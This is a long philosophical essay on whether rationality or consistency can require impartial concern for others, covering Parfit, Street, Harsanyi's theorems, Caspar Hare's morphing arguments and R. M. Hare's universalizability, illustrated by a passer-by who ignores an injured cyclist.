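Discussing Jane and her hamburger, one participant in the LessWrong debate argued that if harming cows really is bad, we must believe so to reason well, and someone who believes it plausibly shouldn't harm them. Critics replied that good reasoning can't create the facts we should believe. Similarly, under the norms of evidence, an astronomer should believe in a ninth planet if the observations support one, but those norms don't make the planet exist.

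The reply is correct, but it doesn't count against realism about value. It means that neither realists nor Hume's followers can use the norms of belief to settle whether the cyclist's agony is worth preventing. Realists therefore need other support, and they usually appeal to cases in which an end seems plainly mistaken.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known case is a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those he will have on a *future* Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds what happens to him as much as anyone would. But when planning ahead, he will choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, knowing he will regret it.

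Parfit designed the example so that Hume could not blame the man's preference on a false belief. The man knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He has also not chosen poor means to his ends. Hume would therefore have to find him odd but not unreasonable, while Parfit thought it irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

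Saying exactly what the man has got wrong is harder. A short blog post, *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), calls his preference arbitrary because it fails to treat like cases alike. That seems right, but it isn't enough for Parfit's purposes. Chappell points out that a subjectivist, who thinks that a person's reasons come from her desires, can agree that desires should avoid arbitrary distinctions. The subjectivist can add that any desire is acceptable if it fits with the person's other desires. The man could also remove his inconsistency by becoming indifferent to agony on *every* future day, but most of us would think that he had got worse. If that's right, his original mistake was both to single out Tuesdays and to fail to see that agony is worth avoiding.

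In 2011 Parfit turned this thought into a general argument against subjectivism. He claimed that we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it. Subjectivists seem unable to say this about someone who doesn't now care about his future agony. David Sobel replied that they could add the principle that if a person *will* have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it later. By this principle, the man has a reason on Sunday to book the Wednesday operation, because on Tuesday he will badly want the pain to stop.

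Sobel's principle gives a sensible answer about what the man should do but, as Chappell observes, it doesn't explain why he should *want* to avoid the agony. It also treats his Tuesday desire for relief the same as an equally strong desire to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it. Subjectivists who think a person's reasons must depend on what she cares about now will find the principle hard to accept.

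### Street's coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street rejects Parfit's verdict. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising her argument, she thinks the man looks much less irrational once we imagine him in detail, and she considers two versions of him.

In the version closest to Parfit's description, his preferences change at midnight. On Sunday he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. It is almost as if someone else took over his body once a week, which makes the case harder to judge because it begins to resemble one person harming another.

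Street calls the man in the other version Indy. He is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, because some peculiar evolutionary history has given him a weekly spell of detachment, like that of a monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it is sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

The post objects that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it was Tuesday. So his preference may follow how the pain feels and not when it happens. To separate the two, the post offers him a choice:

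- On Tuesday, a machine will make him suffer intensely. It will also convince him that it is Wednesday, or otherwise ensure that he doesn't feel detached.
- On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man, since Indy seemed sane mainly because his Tuesdays weren't so bad. But it doesn't show that someone who knowingly chose the machine on Tuesday would be making a mistake. It relies for that on our sense that the choice is crazy, which is what Parfit already relied on.

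Street has a more general reason to resist, which applies even to that man. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on her values and what follows from them. She has imagined eccentrics with perfectly coherent values, including a Caligula who delights in torture and a man devoted to counting blades of grass. Street thinks they make no mistake, because each has the facts right and could reflect forever without finding anything in his own outlook that counted against his ends.

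Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, accepts that these outlooks are coherent but thinks that they are wrong in substance. The right values, he argues, would have the same structure as Caligula's with different content, so it shouldn't trouble us that our own values share that structure. He also admits that he can't defend this without relying on his own moral judgements, and that a committed sceptic won't find it convincing. His aim is to show that realists can reasonably keep their view. (Street has a separate argument against realism, based on evolution.)

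Both positions have implications that are hard to accept. Street has to say that nothing counts against Caligula's cruelty from Caligula's own point of view, which many people find unbelievable. Chappell has to say that Caligula could be badly mistaken and have no way of finding out, however long and carefully he thought. On Chappell's view, Vera too would have overlooked a reason, but we might be unable to show it to her from anything she already accepts.

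### Whether moral reasons are stranger than reasons for belief

Many philosophers reject realism about value because reasons that apply to people whatever they want seem too strange to exist. Elson (2021), in *Companions in Guilt*, describes the most extreme result, moral error theory, which holds that no claim such as "murder is wrong" is true. The usual argument for it comes from J. L. Mackie, who thought such claims could be true only if the world contained very "queer" properties.

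Terence Cuneo replied in 2007 that reasons for belief are strange in just the same way. Suppose the departure board shows a train to London at 8:25. That seems to be a reason to believe that the train leaves at 8:25, whether or not the passenger wants to believe it, just as the filmgoer in Kelly's example has reason to believe the ending she didn't want to hear. Cuneo's argument goes like this:

1. If moral reasons can't exist because they would apply to people whatever they wanted, then reasons for belief can't exist either.
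2. But there are reasons for belief, and they do apply to people whatever they want.
3. So this kind of strangeness is no ground for rejecting moral reasons.

An error theorist could reject the second premise, but Cuneo thinks this would be disastrous for her, because there would then be no reason to believe anything, including her own theory. No belief would be better justified than any other, and no argument could support its conclusion. Rach Cosker-Rowland added in 2013 that nobody would know anything, since knowledge requires justification.

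Christopher Cowie, who also defended the instrumental view of epistemic rationality, thinks that the error theorist can escape this argument. In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), he distinguishes reasons from evidence, which supports a claim by making it more probable. An error theorist can agree that the board makes an 8:25 departure more probable, but deny that this gives anyone a reason to believe it regardless of what they want. She already denies that torturing innocent people is wrong, so having to deny this too is unlikely to make her abandon her theory.

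Her reply also deals with the disasters. A theory can be true and well supported by evidence even if nobody has that sort of reason to believe it. The evidence can still support some conclusions better than others, and she can say that knowledge requires no other justification.

To block her reply, Cuneo would have to show that evidential support and a reason for belief are the same thing. Cowie argues that his case fails whether they are or not:

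- Suppose they are different. Then the error theorist can accept all the evidence there is and still reject the second premise. Cowie finds this option plausible because of trivial truths. If someone has evidence about a matter that makes no difference to her or anyone else, it clearly supports a conclusion, but it is less clear that it counts in favour of her *believing* the conclusion. Evidence might be like the rules of etiquette, which give a person a real reason only if she has some reason to take part.
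- Suppose they are the same. Then a reason for belief is just a fact about probability, and there is nothing very strange about it. Nobody has found a similar account of moral reasons that apply to people whatever they want. So reasons for belief could exist even if moral reasons were too strange to, and the first premise is false.

This is an ingenious argument, but part of it depends on what probability is. Facts about probability might be as strange as moral reasons. Cowie answers that science can't do without probabilities, which is much less obviously true of moral reasons. A harder objection is that a claim may be probable only to the extent that it is reasonable to believe it. In that case, explaining reasons for belief in terms of probability brings back the notion that was supposed to be strange. Cowie replies that the parity argument and this view of probability seem independent.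 That seems right, but his second option looks much weaker if the view is true.

Defenders of the parity argument also note that it sounds odd to say, "I have plenty of evidence for this, but no reason to believe it." In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie claimed that the argument's two premises are in tension. Cosker-Rowland (2016) replied in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments* that the argument can succeed if moral and epistemic reasons are instances of fundamentally the same relation. A train timetable counts in favour of a belief, and someone's pain counts in favour of phoning for help. If "counts in favour of" means the same in both cases, it is hard to see how philosophers could explain away the relation in one and not the other. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it does mean the same.

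Even if Cuneo's argument succeeded completely, it would help the case against Vera only a little. Someone who accepts reasons for belief could no longer reject moral reasons as too strange, but could still doubt that any exist, or that the cyclist's pain gives Vera one.

### Building values into rationality

Another strategy is to define a rational person more richly, as someone who is free, well informed and impartial, and to say that the right ultimate values are the ones she would choose. Rem Edwards objected in *On Being 'Rational' About Norms* (1967) that there is no single conception of rationality that everyone must accept, and that any conception rich enough to justify a person's ultimate norms is itself evaluative. If we ask what such a person would choose, we are already treating freedom, enlightenment and impartiality as valuable.

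The objection is especially damaging to arguments for impartiality. If we describe the ideal chooser as impartial, she will unsurprisingly choose impartial principles, and Vera can ask why she should follow the chooser's example. If we don't, we have to show that freedom and knowledge would make the chooser impartial.

Edwards thought that all rationality, even logic, involves values, and a realist could use this to defend her own standard of reasoning. If every useful standard contains values, hers isn't especially at fault for containing some. Followers of Hume also make a value judgment when they recommend effective means, but they don't claim to derive anyone's ultimate ends from it. Someone who wants to derive impartiality from rationality has to include more in her definition of rationality and defend what she adds.

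### From realism to impartial action

Even if the realists are right, the truths about value might not include impartiality. Parfit's example concerns a man's *own* future agony, so even if it succeeds, it shows only that some degree of prudence is rationally required. It could be true that everyone's agony is equally worth preventing, or that each person has most reason to prevent her own agony or her children's. Parfit mentioned the view that we are all rationally required to care about the needs of others, but he deliberately left it open. Even if that view is correct, we could care about others' needs without giving them equal weight.

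A realist could even be an egoist. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) argues that egoism has to rest on a substantive idea of what is good, since it is a view about which ends people should pursue. If she is right, egoists depend on truths about value as much as their opponents do, though they like to present their view as common sense that needs no mysterious values. They would then have to argue with their opponents about what those truths are.

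Even if it is true that we should be impartial, and Vera comes to believe it, she might not care. Yudkowsky, who thinks some moral claims are true, said much the same of the paperclip maximizer.

Korsgaard distinguishes factual mistakes from irrationality in action. Someone who pours herself a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a factual mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her will. She acts irrationally only if she breaks a principle by her own judgement. Korsgaard adds that if a judgement always moved people automatically, nobody could break the corresponding principle, and it would merely describe how people work. So if everyone who saw that the cyclist's pain matters as much as their own would be moved to help, Vera must not have seen it, and her only failure is one of belief. If she can see it and still walk on, her failure is practical, and her accuser needs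 a principle that connects her values with her beliefs about value.

On one plausible principle of this kind, a woman who sincerely thinks she ought to phone for an ambulance but doesn't intend to has attitudes that don't fit together. Allan Gibbard thinks that deciding what one ought to do is deciding what to do, but he allows for people like her. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he holds that the thought "I ought to do this" leads to action only in coherent agents, whose judgements about what they ought to do regulate their motives.

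The principle applies to Vera only if she thinks that *she* ought to phone. She could agree that the cyclist's pain is bad, and exactly as bad as the same pain would be in her own leg, without concluding anything about what she should do. Her beliefs about his pain would then be true, and her plan to walk home wouldn't conflict with any judgement of hers about how to act.

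## What consistency among preferences rules out

Whatever Vera believes about value, her preferences could still conflict with one another. Decision theorists have worked out fairly exactly the conditions a set of preferences must meet to be consistent. Hume's followers can accept most of these conditions, because they don't depend on whether anyone's ends are good.

### Four conditions on preference

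The standard theory has four conditions, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state for options that may involve chance. For someone choosing a drink, they come to this:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, then she likes tea at least as much as juice.
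- Independence: if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice.
- Continuity: if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, then some gamble between tea and juice is good enough to beat coffee, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to it.

A person who meets all four conditions acts as if she had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

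The numbers come from her choices. Suppose we give tea, her favourite, a utility of 1 and juice a utility of 0. We then find a gamble between tea and juice that she likes as much as a guaranteed cup of coffee. If that gamble has a 70 percent chance of tea, coffee has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us swap the coffee for that gamble in any larger gamble, which is why the utilities combine by the ordinary rules of probability.

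Utility is different from both money and a person's own welfare. *Decision Theory FAQ* gives the example of a penniless person for whom $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1,000 and $3 million a utility of 1,500. She should take a certain $1 million, with a utility of 1,000, over an even chance of $3 million or nothing, which has an expected utility of 750. The soldier who threw himself on the grenade gave the highest utility to an outcome in which he died.

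### What a cycle costs

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea breaks the transitivity condition. Suppose she has a cup of tea and will pay 10p for any swap she prefers:

1. She hands over the tea and 10p, and gets juice.
2. She hands over the juice and 10p, and gets coffee.
3. She hands over the coffee and 10p, and gets tea.

She now has the tea she started with, is 30p poorer, and is ready to make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump. She is worse off by her own standards, since she would rather have the tea and the 30p than the tea alone.

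If she foresaw the whole series of swaps, she might refuse the first one, so the pump doesn't quite prove that cycles are irrational. But she would then be turning down a drink she prefers at a price she thinks worth paying. And if someone offered her all three drinks at once, she would also prefer one of the others to whichever she took. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, mentions both problems in explaining why transitivity matters for rational choice.

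Vera prefers a free minute to a minute on the phone, and a minute on the phone to breaking her own leg. These preferences don't form a cycle, so ignoring strangers doesn't by itself expose her to a money pump, a series of trades she would accept one by one but that together leave her worse off.

### Egoism and impartiality both pass

Suppose Vera has to choose between two options. Option A gives her 10 units of welfare and a stranger 0, while option B gives her 8 and the stranger 20. Let *s* be the share of her concern that goes to herself, so that the stranger gets the rest. She scores each option like this:

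*s* × her welfare + (1 − *s*) × the stranger's welfare

| Value of *s* | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only she counts) | 10 | 8 | A |
| 10/11 | 9.09 | 9.09 | either |
| 1/2 (both count equally) | 5 | 14 | B |
| 0 (only the stranger counts) | 0 | 20 | B |

The choice flips at *s* = 10/11, where she gives herself ten times as much weight as the stranger. This corresponds to *w* = 1/10, since *w* is the stranger's weight when her own is 1. The ratio is ten because B leaves her 2 worse off and the stranger 20 better off.

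Every value of *s* from 0 to 1 satisfies all four conditions. Whichever she uses, each outcome gets a single number, and each gamble gets the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their chances. We can always compare two numbers, and their order is never circular. A spiteful person who gives the stranger's welfare a negative weight also satisfies the conditions, as does Clippy, who scores options by counting paperclips.

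The four conditions forbid some mixtures. Vera can't use an *s* of 1/2 on weekdays and 1 at weekends unless the day of the week itself matters to her. But the conditions allow it to matter. They require her to be consistent about whatever she cares about, and limiting what she can care about requires a further premise.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, got a striking result by applying the conditions twice, to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, the premises are:

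1. For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person meets the four conditions.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall meets them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a version of what economists call the Pareto principle.)

The theorem says that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

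Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Ann is fond of apples and Bob of strawberries. We can compare two coin tosses:

- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

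In both coin tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good overall. If we count the outcome with two coconuts as 0, the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is the value of giving only Ann her apple plus the value of giving only Bob his strawberry.

However, the theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. Giving them these fruits is worth 0.58 overall if the weights are 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob, and 0.55 if the weights are equal. Both sets of weights satisfy every premise.

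To make the weights equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a Principle of Impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ann would be as well off with a banana as Bob would be with one, and the same is true of a coconut. Then giving Ann the banana and Bob the coconut must be as good as the reverse. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first allocation would be four times as good as the second, so the principle excludes those weights. The argument therefore reaches equal weights by assuming impartiality, and the principle also assumes that we can compare one person's well-being with another's.

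The theorem doesn't show that Vera must give the cyclist any weight. Karni and Weymark point out that the overall ranking could be one individual's ethical preferences. If it were Vera's, the Pareto principle would require her to give him *some* weight, because she would have to prefer phoning whenever it was better for him and no worse for her. But a person who doesn't care about the cyclist has no reason to accept this principle as a condition on her own preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) call Harsanyi's postulates "ethically loaded", and this one clearly is. In 1955 Harsanyi assumed only that prospects equally good for everyone are equally good overall. An egoist can accept that, because prospects equally good for everyone are equally good for her. Under this assumption, the weights can be zero or even negative.

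People who do care about others have also objected to the premises. The second coin toss guarantees that one person does better than the other, while the first may leave them equally well off. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject this sort of Pareto principle.

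The best-known objection, from Amartya Sen, is that the theorem adds up utilities, not amounts of well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with 0 have a total utility of about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Greaves replies that this is only a dispute about words, because "well-being" never had a precise enough scale. I would not go quite that far, but the dispute matters little here.

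 Both rankings are impartial, since neither changes when the two people swap places.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Two years before the aggregation theorem, Harsanyi published another argument, which explicitly assumes impartiality. He imagined an observer who has to choose between states of society without knowing who she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If she ends up as Ann, she will have Ann's tastes and circumstances. Harsanyi held that one state is morally better than another if such an observer would rationally prefer it.

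An observer with an even chance of being Vera or the stranger expects 5 from option A and 14 from option B, so she picks B even if she cares only about herself. Together, self-interest and good reasoning can seem to have produced impartiality.

But the probabilities are doing the work that *s* did before. Give the observer a 95 percent chance of being Vera, and A is worth 9.5 to her while B is worth 8.6, so she picks A. An equal chance of being each person is equal weight in another form. Harsanyi defended it as a description of the *moral* point of view, which Greaves reports he took to give equal and positive weight to each person's interests. Vera can agree that this is what morality is like. She knows perfectly well that she isn't the cyclist, and she can ask why she should act on the preferences she would have if she didn't know. (Whether she must grant him any claim she would make in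 his place is a matter of universalizability, which the four conditions don't include.)

### Caspar Hare on the near and the far

In *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), Caspar Hare assumes much less than Harsanyi does with his impartial observer. Hare assumes only that a decent person has some reason to prefer that a particular person be better off. This reason needn't be equally strong for everyone, and other considerations can outweigh it. He then adds consistency conditions and tries to show that we can't rationally attach great importance to the boundaries between people.

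One of his arguments concerns someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but wouldn't give the same amount to save a starving child far away. The comparison between the two children comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Hare imagines the same child, Ned, in both situations, but with less at stake in the pond. The numbers here are only for illustration:

| State of affairs | Rescuer's welfare | Ned's welfare |
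|---|---|---|
| Ned is far away and she saves him | 90 | 60 |
| Ned is in the pond and she saves him | 90 | 40 |
| Ned is in the pond and she leaves him | 100 | −10 |
| Ned is far away and she leaves him | 100 | −30 |

The top row is better for Ned than the second and no worse for her, so goodwill requires her to prefer it. She prefers the second row to the third because she would save a child from a pond. She must also prefer the third to the fourth for Ned's sake. By transitivity, she must prefer saving him when he is far away to leaving him there. If she doesn't, her preferences are circular, like those of the person with the tea.

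In *Dominance Arguments and Singer's Pond* (2014), Chappell objected that the costs to her may differ. Leaving a child in a pond brings guilt and shame, and saving one distant child may pressure her to save many more. Hare replied that we can add other costs to the pond rescue until the two cases balance, as long as she would still be required to save the child. Chappell accepted that we could probably do this.

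A commenter under the post objected more bluntly that nothing stops a person from judging nearby suffering to be worse. Chappell answered that most of us wouldn't be willing to build our preferences around anything so arbitrary. That seems true of most of us, but the answer relies on what we already find reasonable to care about. The four conditions alone wouldn't rule out such a judgment.

Weymark (2013), in *Must One Be an Ogre to Rationally Prefer Aiding the Nearby*, also shows that Hare's original 2007 argument is valid only if the nearby person and the distant person are the same, which they almost never are in real life. Hare still needs some way to extend the argument from Ned to a different child.

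### Turning one person into another

Many philosophers think it makes sense to weigh losses against gains within one life but not across lives. In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare (2009) argued against this view by imagining a long series of possible worlds in which one person gradually turns into another.

The series relies on the modest claim that anyone could have been very slightly different in any respect. Amy could have been a millimetre taller, or a little fonder of jazz. Philosophers call this slightly different Amy her counterpart. That counterpart has counterparts of her own who differ from Amy a bit more, and a long enough chain of them leads to someone exactly like Brian.

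Suppose that Amy will have a life worth 50 and Brian a life worth 10, and consider 101 worlds:

1. In World 1, Amy has 50 and Brian has 10.
2. In World 2, the person in Amy's position has 50.01 and is very slightly more like Brian. The person in Brian's position has 10.01 and is very slightly more like Amy.
3. Each later world repeats these small changes.
4. In World 101, the person with the better life has 51 and is just like Brian. The person with the worse life has 11 and is just like Amy.

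Each world contains counterparts of the two people in the world before it, and both are better off. Someone with goodwill towards each of them therefore prefers each world to the one before it. By transitivity, a decent and rational person prefers World 101 to World 1, even though Amy loses 39 and Brian gains 41.

If this argument works, it rules out even slight favouritism. Someone who gave Amy 52 percent of the weight and Brian 48 percent would score World 1 at 30.8 and World 101 at 30.2, and so would wrongly prefer World 1. The same holds even if Amy is that person's daughter. Hare calls the resulting requirement anonymous benevolence. Under it, we must prefer one outcome to another if, ignoring who is who, some positions are better and none is worse.

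Anonymous benevolence doesn't settle every conflict. If Amy would drop from 50 to 20 while Brian rose from 10 to 45, the better position would fall from 50 to 45 and the worse position would rise from 10 to 20, and the argument wouldn't determine which outcome to prefer. But it would give us impartiality about who occupies each position, without anyone having assumed it.

### Objections to the morphing argument

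This is a strong conclusion to draw from such modest premises. Reviewing *The Limits of Kindness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Chappell notes that the conclusion would require parents to prefer that better-off children existed in place of their own. Harman (2015) describes an even more startling case. You have just rescued Amy by boat, and you can reach Brian and Celia only by killing her painlessly and using her body as fuel. Hare imagines morphing the three of them and concludes that you should kill her.

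Harman points out that the worlds in that series also differ in what *you* do. A decent person might stop preferring the next world once it involves killing someone. Hare thinks this would show more concern for keeping her own hands clean than for the people involved. He supposes that the person aboard is taped inside a gorilla suit, so that you can't tell which of the three it is. On Harman's reading, each of them then has a one-third chance of survival if you refrain and a two-thirds chance if you kill the person in the suit, so concern for each favours killing. Harman suggests replying, on behalf of the person in the suit (call them Sam), that killing Sam doesn't give Sam a two-thirds chance of survival.

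Chappell's main objection, first made in *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011), is that love attaches to actual people. Suppose a father has a disabled son, Jack, and a series of possible worlds leads from Jack to a happier child, Jill. The father will gladly move along the series as long as each child is a counterpart of Jack. At some point the series reaches a child who is a counterpart of the previous child but not of Jack, and the father could reasonably stop there.

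Hare replied in the comments under the post. He asked what the father would choose if he no longer believed that Jack's world was actual, and knew only that one of two neighbouring worlds was. Hare argued that if the father knew his child, whoever it was, would be better off in one of those worlds, and still didn't want that one, he would lack even minimal goodwill towards his children. He added that a parent who accepts this can still celebrate Jack's birthday and be glad to have had him. Chappell found the reply fairly convincing for each step, though the later review returns to some doubts about it.

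Even if every step is sound, it may not follow that the father must choose Jill's world over Jack's. In *Option-Dependent Preferences* (2011), Chappell considers a series of four worlds, with Jack's first, Jill's last, and two other babies' worlds in between. If all four are available, we must reject each of the first three for the sake of the child in it, who could have been better off. If only Jack's and Jill's are available, nobody in either would be better off in the other, so we may choose either.

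Hare's principle against this is that removing an option we wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change what we choose. The principle is usually a good rule, but it has exceptions. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take the small slice when the only other one is medium, and the medium slice when there is also a large one. She isn't confused in letting the other slices affect her choice. Chappell thinks the middle worlds matter in a similar way, because each one adds a child whose interests we have to consider.

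### Incomplete preferences and infinite worlds

The morphing argument also assumes that each life in the series is at least as good as the one before. That comparison looked easy when the lives had values from 50 to 51, but some lives may be too different to compare so exactly.

Suppose a rescuer has no preference between saving Andy in three hours and saving Ben in three hours. If she were exactly indifferent, cutting Andy's wait to two and a half hours should make her prefer saving him. If she still has no preference, she has violated completeness. Hare calls such preferences "sweetening-insensitive" and thinks they can be reasonable.

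This concession limits Harman's argument. If neither Amy's life nor Brian's is better, and the two are not equally good, no series of improvements can lead from her life to his, because his would then be better. Harman says that Amy is therefore safe from becoming fuel if you know enough about her. It is odd that her safety depends on your knowledge and not on any relationship between you.

Hare thinks a rescuer who doesn't know which man is where can still compare the prospects that each choice gives them. Suppose rowing left will save one of the two men, Andy and Ben, in three hours, rowing right will save the other in two and a half, and each man is equally likely to be in either place. Rowing right gives both men a better prospect, so on Hare's view she should row right. The rival view is that she needn't have a preference now, because she would have none if she knew all the facts. Hare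 prefers his own view but calls the choice between the two views a difficult, open problem.

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue in *The Case for Comparability* (2023) that if two things can each be ranked as good at all, one must be at least as good as the other. If this is true of lives, then lives are always comparable, the morphing argument applies more widely than Hare claimed, and Amy's position is harder to defend.

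The blog post *hare on infinite worlds summary* (2016) describes a different problem for the argument, which arises if there are infinitely many people. Suppose we number everyone with the integers, and that people numbered 1 or higher have a welfare of 2 while everyone else has 1. Pair each person with the person one number higher. Person 0 is paired with someone better off, and everyone else with someone equally well off. By the standard of anonymous benevolence, this world is better than itself. Hare concludes that we can't have goodwill towards everyone in an infinite world.

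### What Vera can consistently prefer

None of these arguments is much use against someone who has no goodwill. If Vera were the rescuer in the table about Ned, she would prefer leaving him to saving him, whether he was near or far, because she would have 100 instead of 90. She would be indifferent between the two ways of leaving him and between the two ways of saving him. Her preferences wouldn't form a cycle, and nobody could use them to lead her through a series of trades that was sure to lose her money.

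The person who would save Ned only from the pond has cyclic preferences, so consistency requires her to change at least one of them. She could start caring about distant children, as Hare hopes. She could also stop caring about the child in the pond, which would make her as consistent as Vera. Hare would say that decency forbids this, and most of us would agree. Consistency can lead a person to extend concern she already has and is determined to keep, but it can't give her that concern or make her keep it.

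## Whether an agent must grant others what it claims for itself

Vera has no concern for the cyclist, so consistency among her preferences doesn't require her to help him. But she does make claims on her own behalf. If she were lying in the road, she would probably say that a passer-by *ought* to stop, and "you ought to help me" seems to commit her to more than "I want you to help me". Some philosophers think that by making such a claim, or even just by acting, she commits herself to granting other people the same claim.

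### What universalizability requires

If Vera says that a colleague ought to repay a loan because he promised to, universalizability requires her to say the same of anyone else who made such a promise, including herself. She can exempt herself if her lender forgave the loan, because that is a general difference between the cases, but not just because she is Vera, since a name picks out a person and not a feature.

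People can meet this requirement more or less thoroughly. J. L. Mackie, the error theorist, distinguished three stages of it in his 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*:

1. Ignore who in particular is involved. A principle may not mention individuals by name, or by words like "me" that do the same job.
2. Imagine oneself in the other person's place, with their health, wealth and position, and ask whether the principle is still acceptable.
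3. Take on the other person's tastes and ideals as well, and look for a principle that is acceptable from that point of view too.

Suppose a landlord who loves silence wants to ban music in his building. He applies the ban to all buildings, including any he might live in as a tenant, so that it doesn't depend on who is involved. When he imagines being one of his own tenants, he still likes the ban because he imagines himself still loving silence. He sees something wrong with it only when he imagines being as devoted to the trumpet as the woman on the third floor is.

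### The egoist's general principle

A rational egoist has no trouble ignoring who is involved. She can say that everyone should pursue their own good, which names nobody and applies to everybody. Vera can accept that the cyclist should pursue *his* good, perhaps by shouting for help or offering her money, and that if she were lying there, a passer-by with nothing to gain should walk on. (G. E. Moore thought the principle contradicted itself, which is a separate charge.)

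A common objection to egoism is that no egoist could want other people to follow her principle, since they would often do so at her expense. Jesse Kalin answered this in 1970 with an example from chess. A player can see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and check her king, while hoping that he doesn't notice. If "ought" means only that he has reason to make the move, the egoist can likewise say that her rivals ought to pursue their own interests without wanting them to succeed.

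Imagining oneself in the other person's place does rule out some selfish principles. "Actuaries on their way home needn't stop for cyclists" contains no names, but Vera might dislike it if she were the cyclist and an actuary were walking past. But a tough-minded egoist could pass this test. She could say that in the cyclist's place she would be out of luck, and the actuary would still have no reason to stop. Like the landlord, who changed places with his tenants but kept his love of silence, she imagines being in the cyclist's place but keeps her egoism.

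She has difficulty when she must take on the cyclist's own aims, because he badly wants an ambulance and doesn't share her philosophy. But a principle acceptable from everyone's point of view needn't be impartial. Nearly everybody wants to be free to favour their own children, so people who took on one another's tastes and ideals might well settle on a principle that permits partial concern. To get equal weights, we need a rule for combining the different points of view.

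### R. M. Hare on the logic of "ought"

R. M. Hare, who introduced the word "universalizability" (and is not the Caspar Hare of the morphing argument), thought that the logic of moral words supplies such a rule. He held that moral judgements are both universalizable and prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely says "he ought to do it" is telling him to do it. On this view, the egoist's appeal to chess fails, because she can't sincerely tell her opponent to move his bishop while hoping that he won't.

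In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare illustrated how the two features work together with a case about debt. Albert owes Bill money, Bill owes Carl money, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. Bill is tempted to say that he ought to have Albert locked up:

1. If Bill ought to lock up Albert for not paying, then anyone in Bill's position ought to do the same to his debtor.
2. Carl is in that position, so Carl ought to lock up Bill.
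3. If Bill sincerely accepts this, he is telling Carl to lock him up.
4. Bill wants nothing of the kind, so he can't sincerely say that he ought to lock up Albert.

It makes no difference if Carl doesn't exist. Bill's judgement also covers imaginary cases, including one in which he is the debtor.

Hare saw that a fanatic could pass this test. A Nazi might care so much about his ideal that he would want to die himself if he turned out to be Jewish. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to answer such people by arguing that anyone who fully represents another person's preference must acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen if they were in that person's place. Suppose the cyclist's wish for an ambulance has a strength of 100 and Vera's wish for a free minute has a strength of 1. Once she fully represents his wish, she has a wish of strength 100 that someone phone for her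 if she is ever in his place. She must prescribe the same thing for both positions, so she follows the stronger wish. If she does this for everyone affected, she adds their preferences together with equal weights, which is a form of utilitarianism.

The argument is ingenious, but its claim about representing preferences is doubtful. A man may know exactly how badly he would want heroin if he were an addict, yet hope now that nobody would give him any. He seems to understand the addict's preference without adopting it, even for the case where he is the addict.

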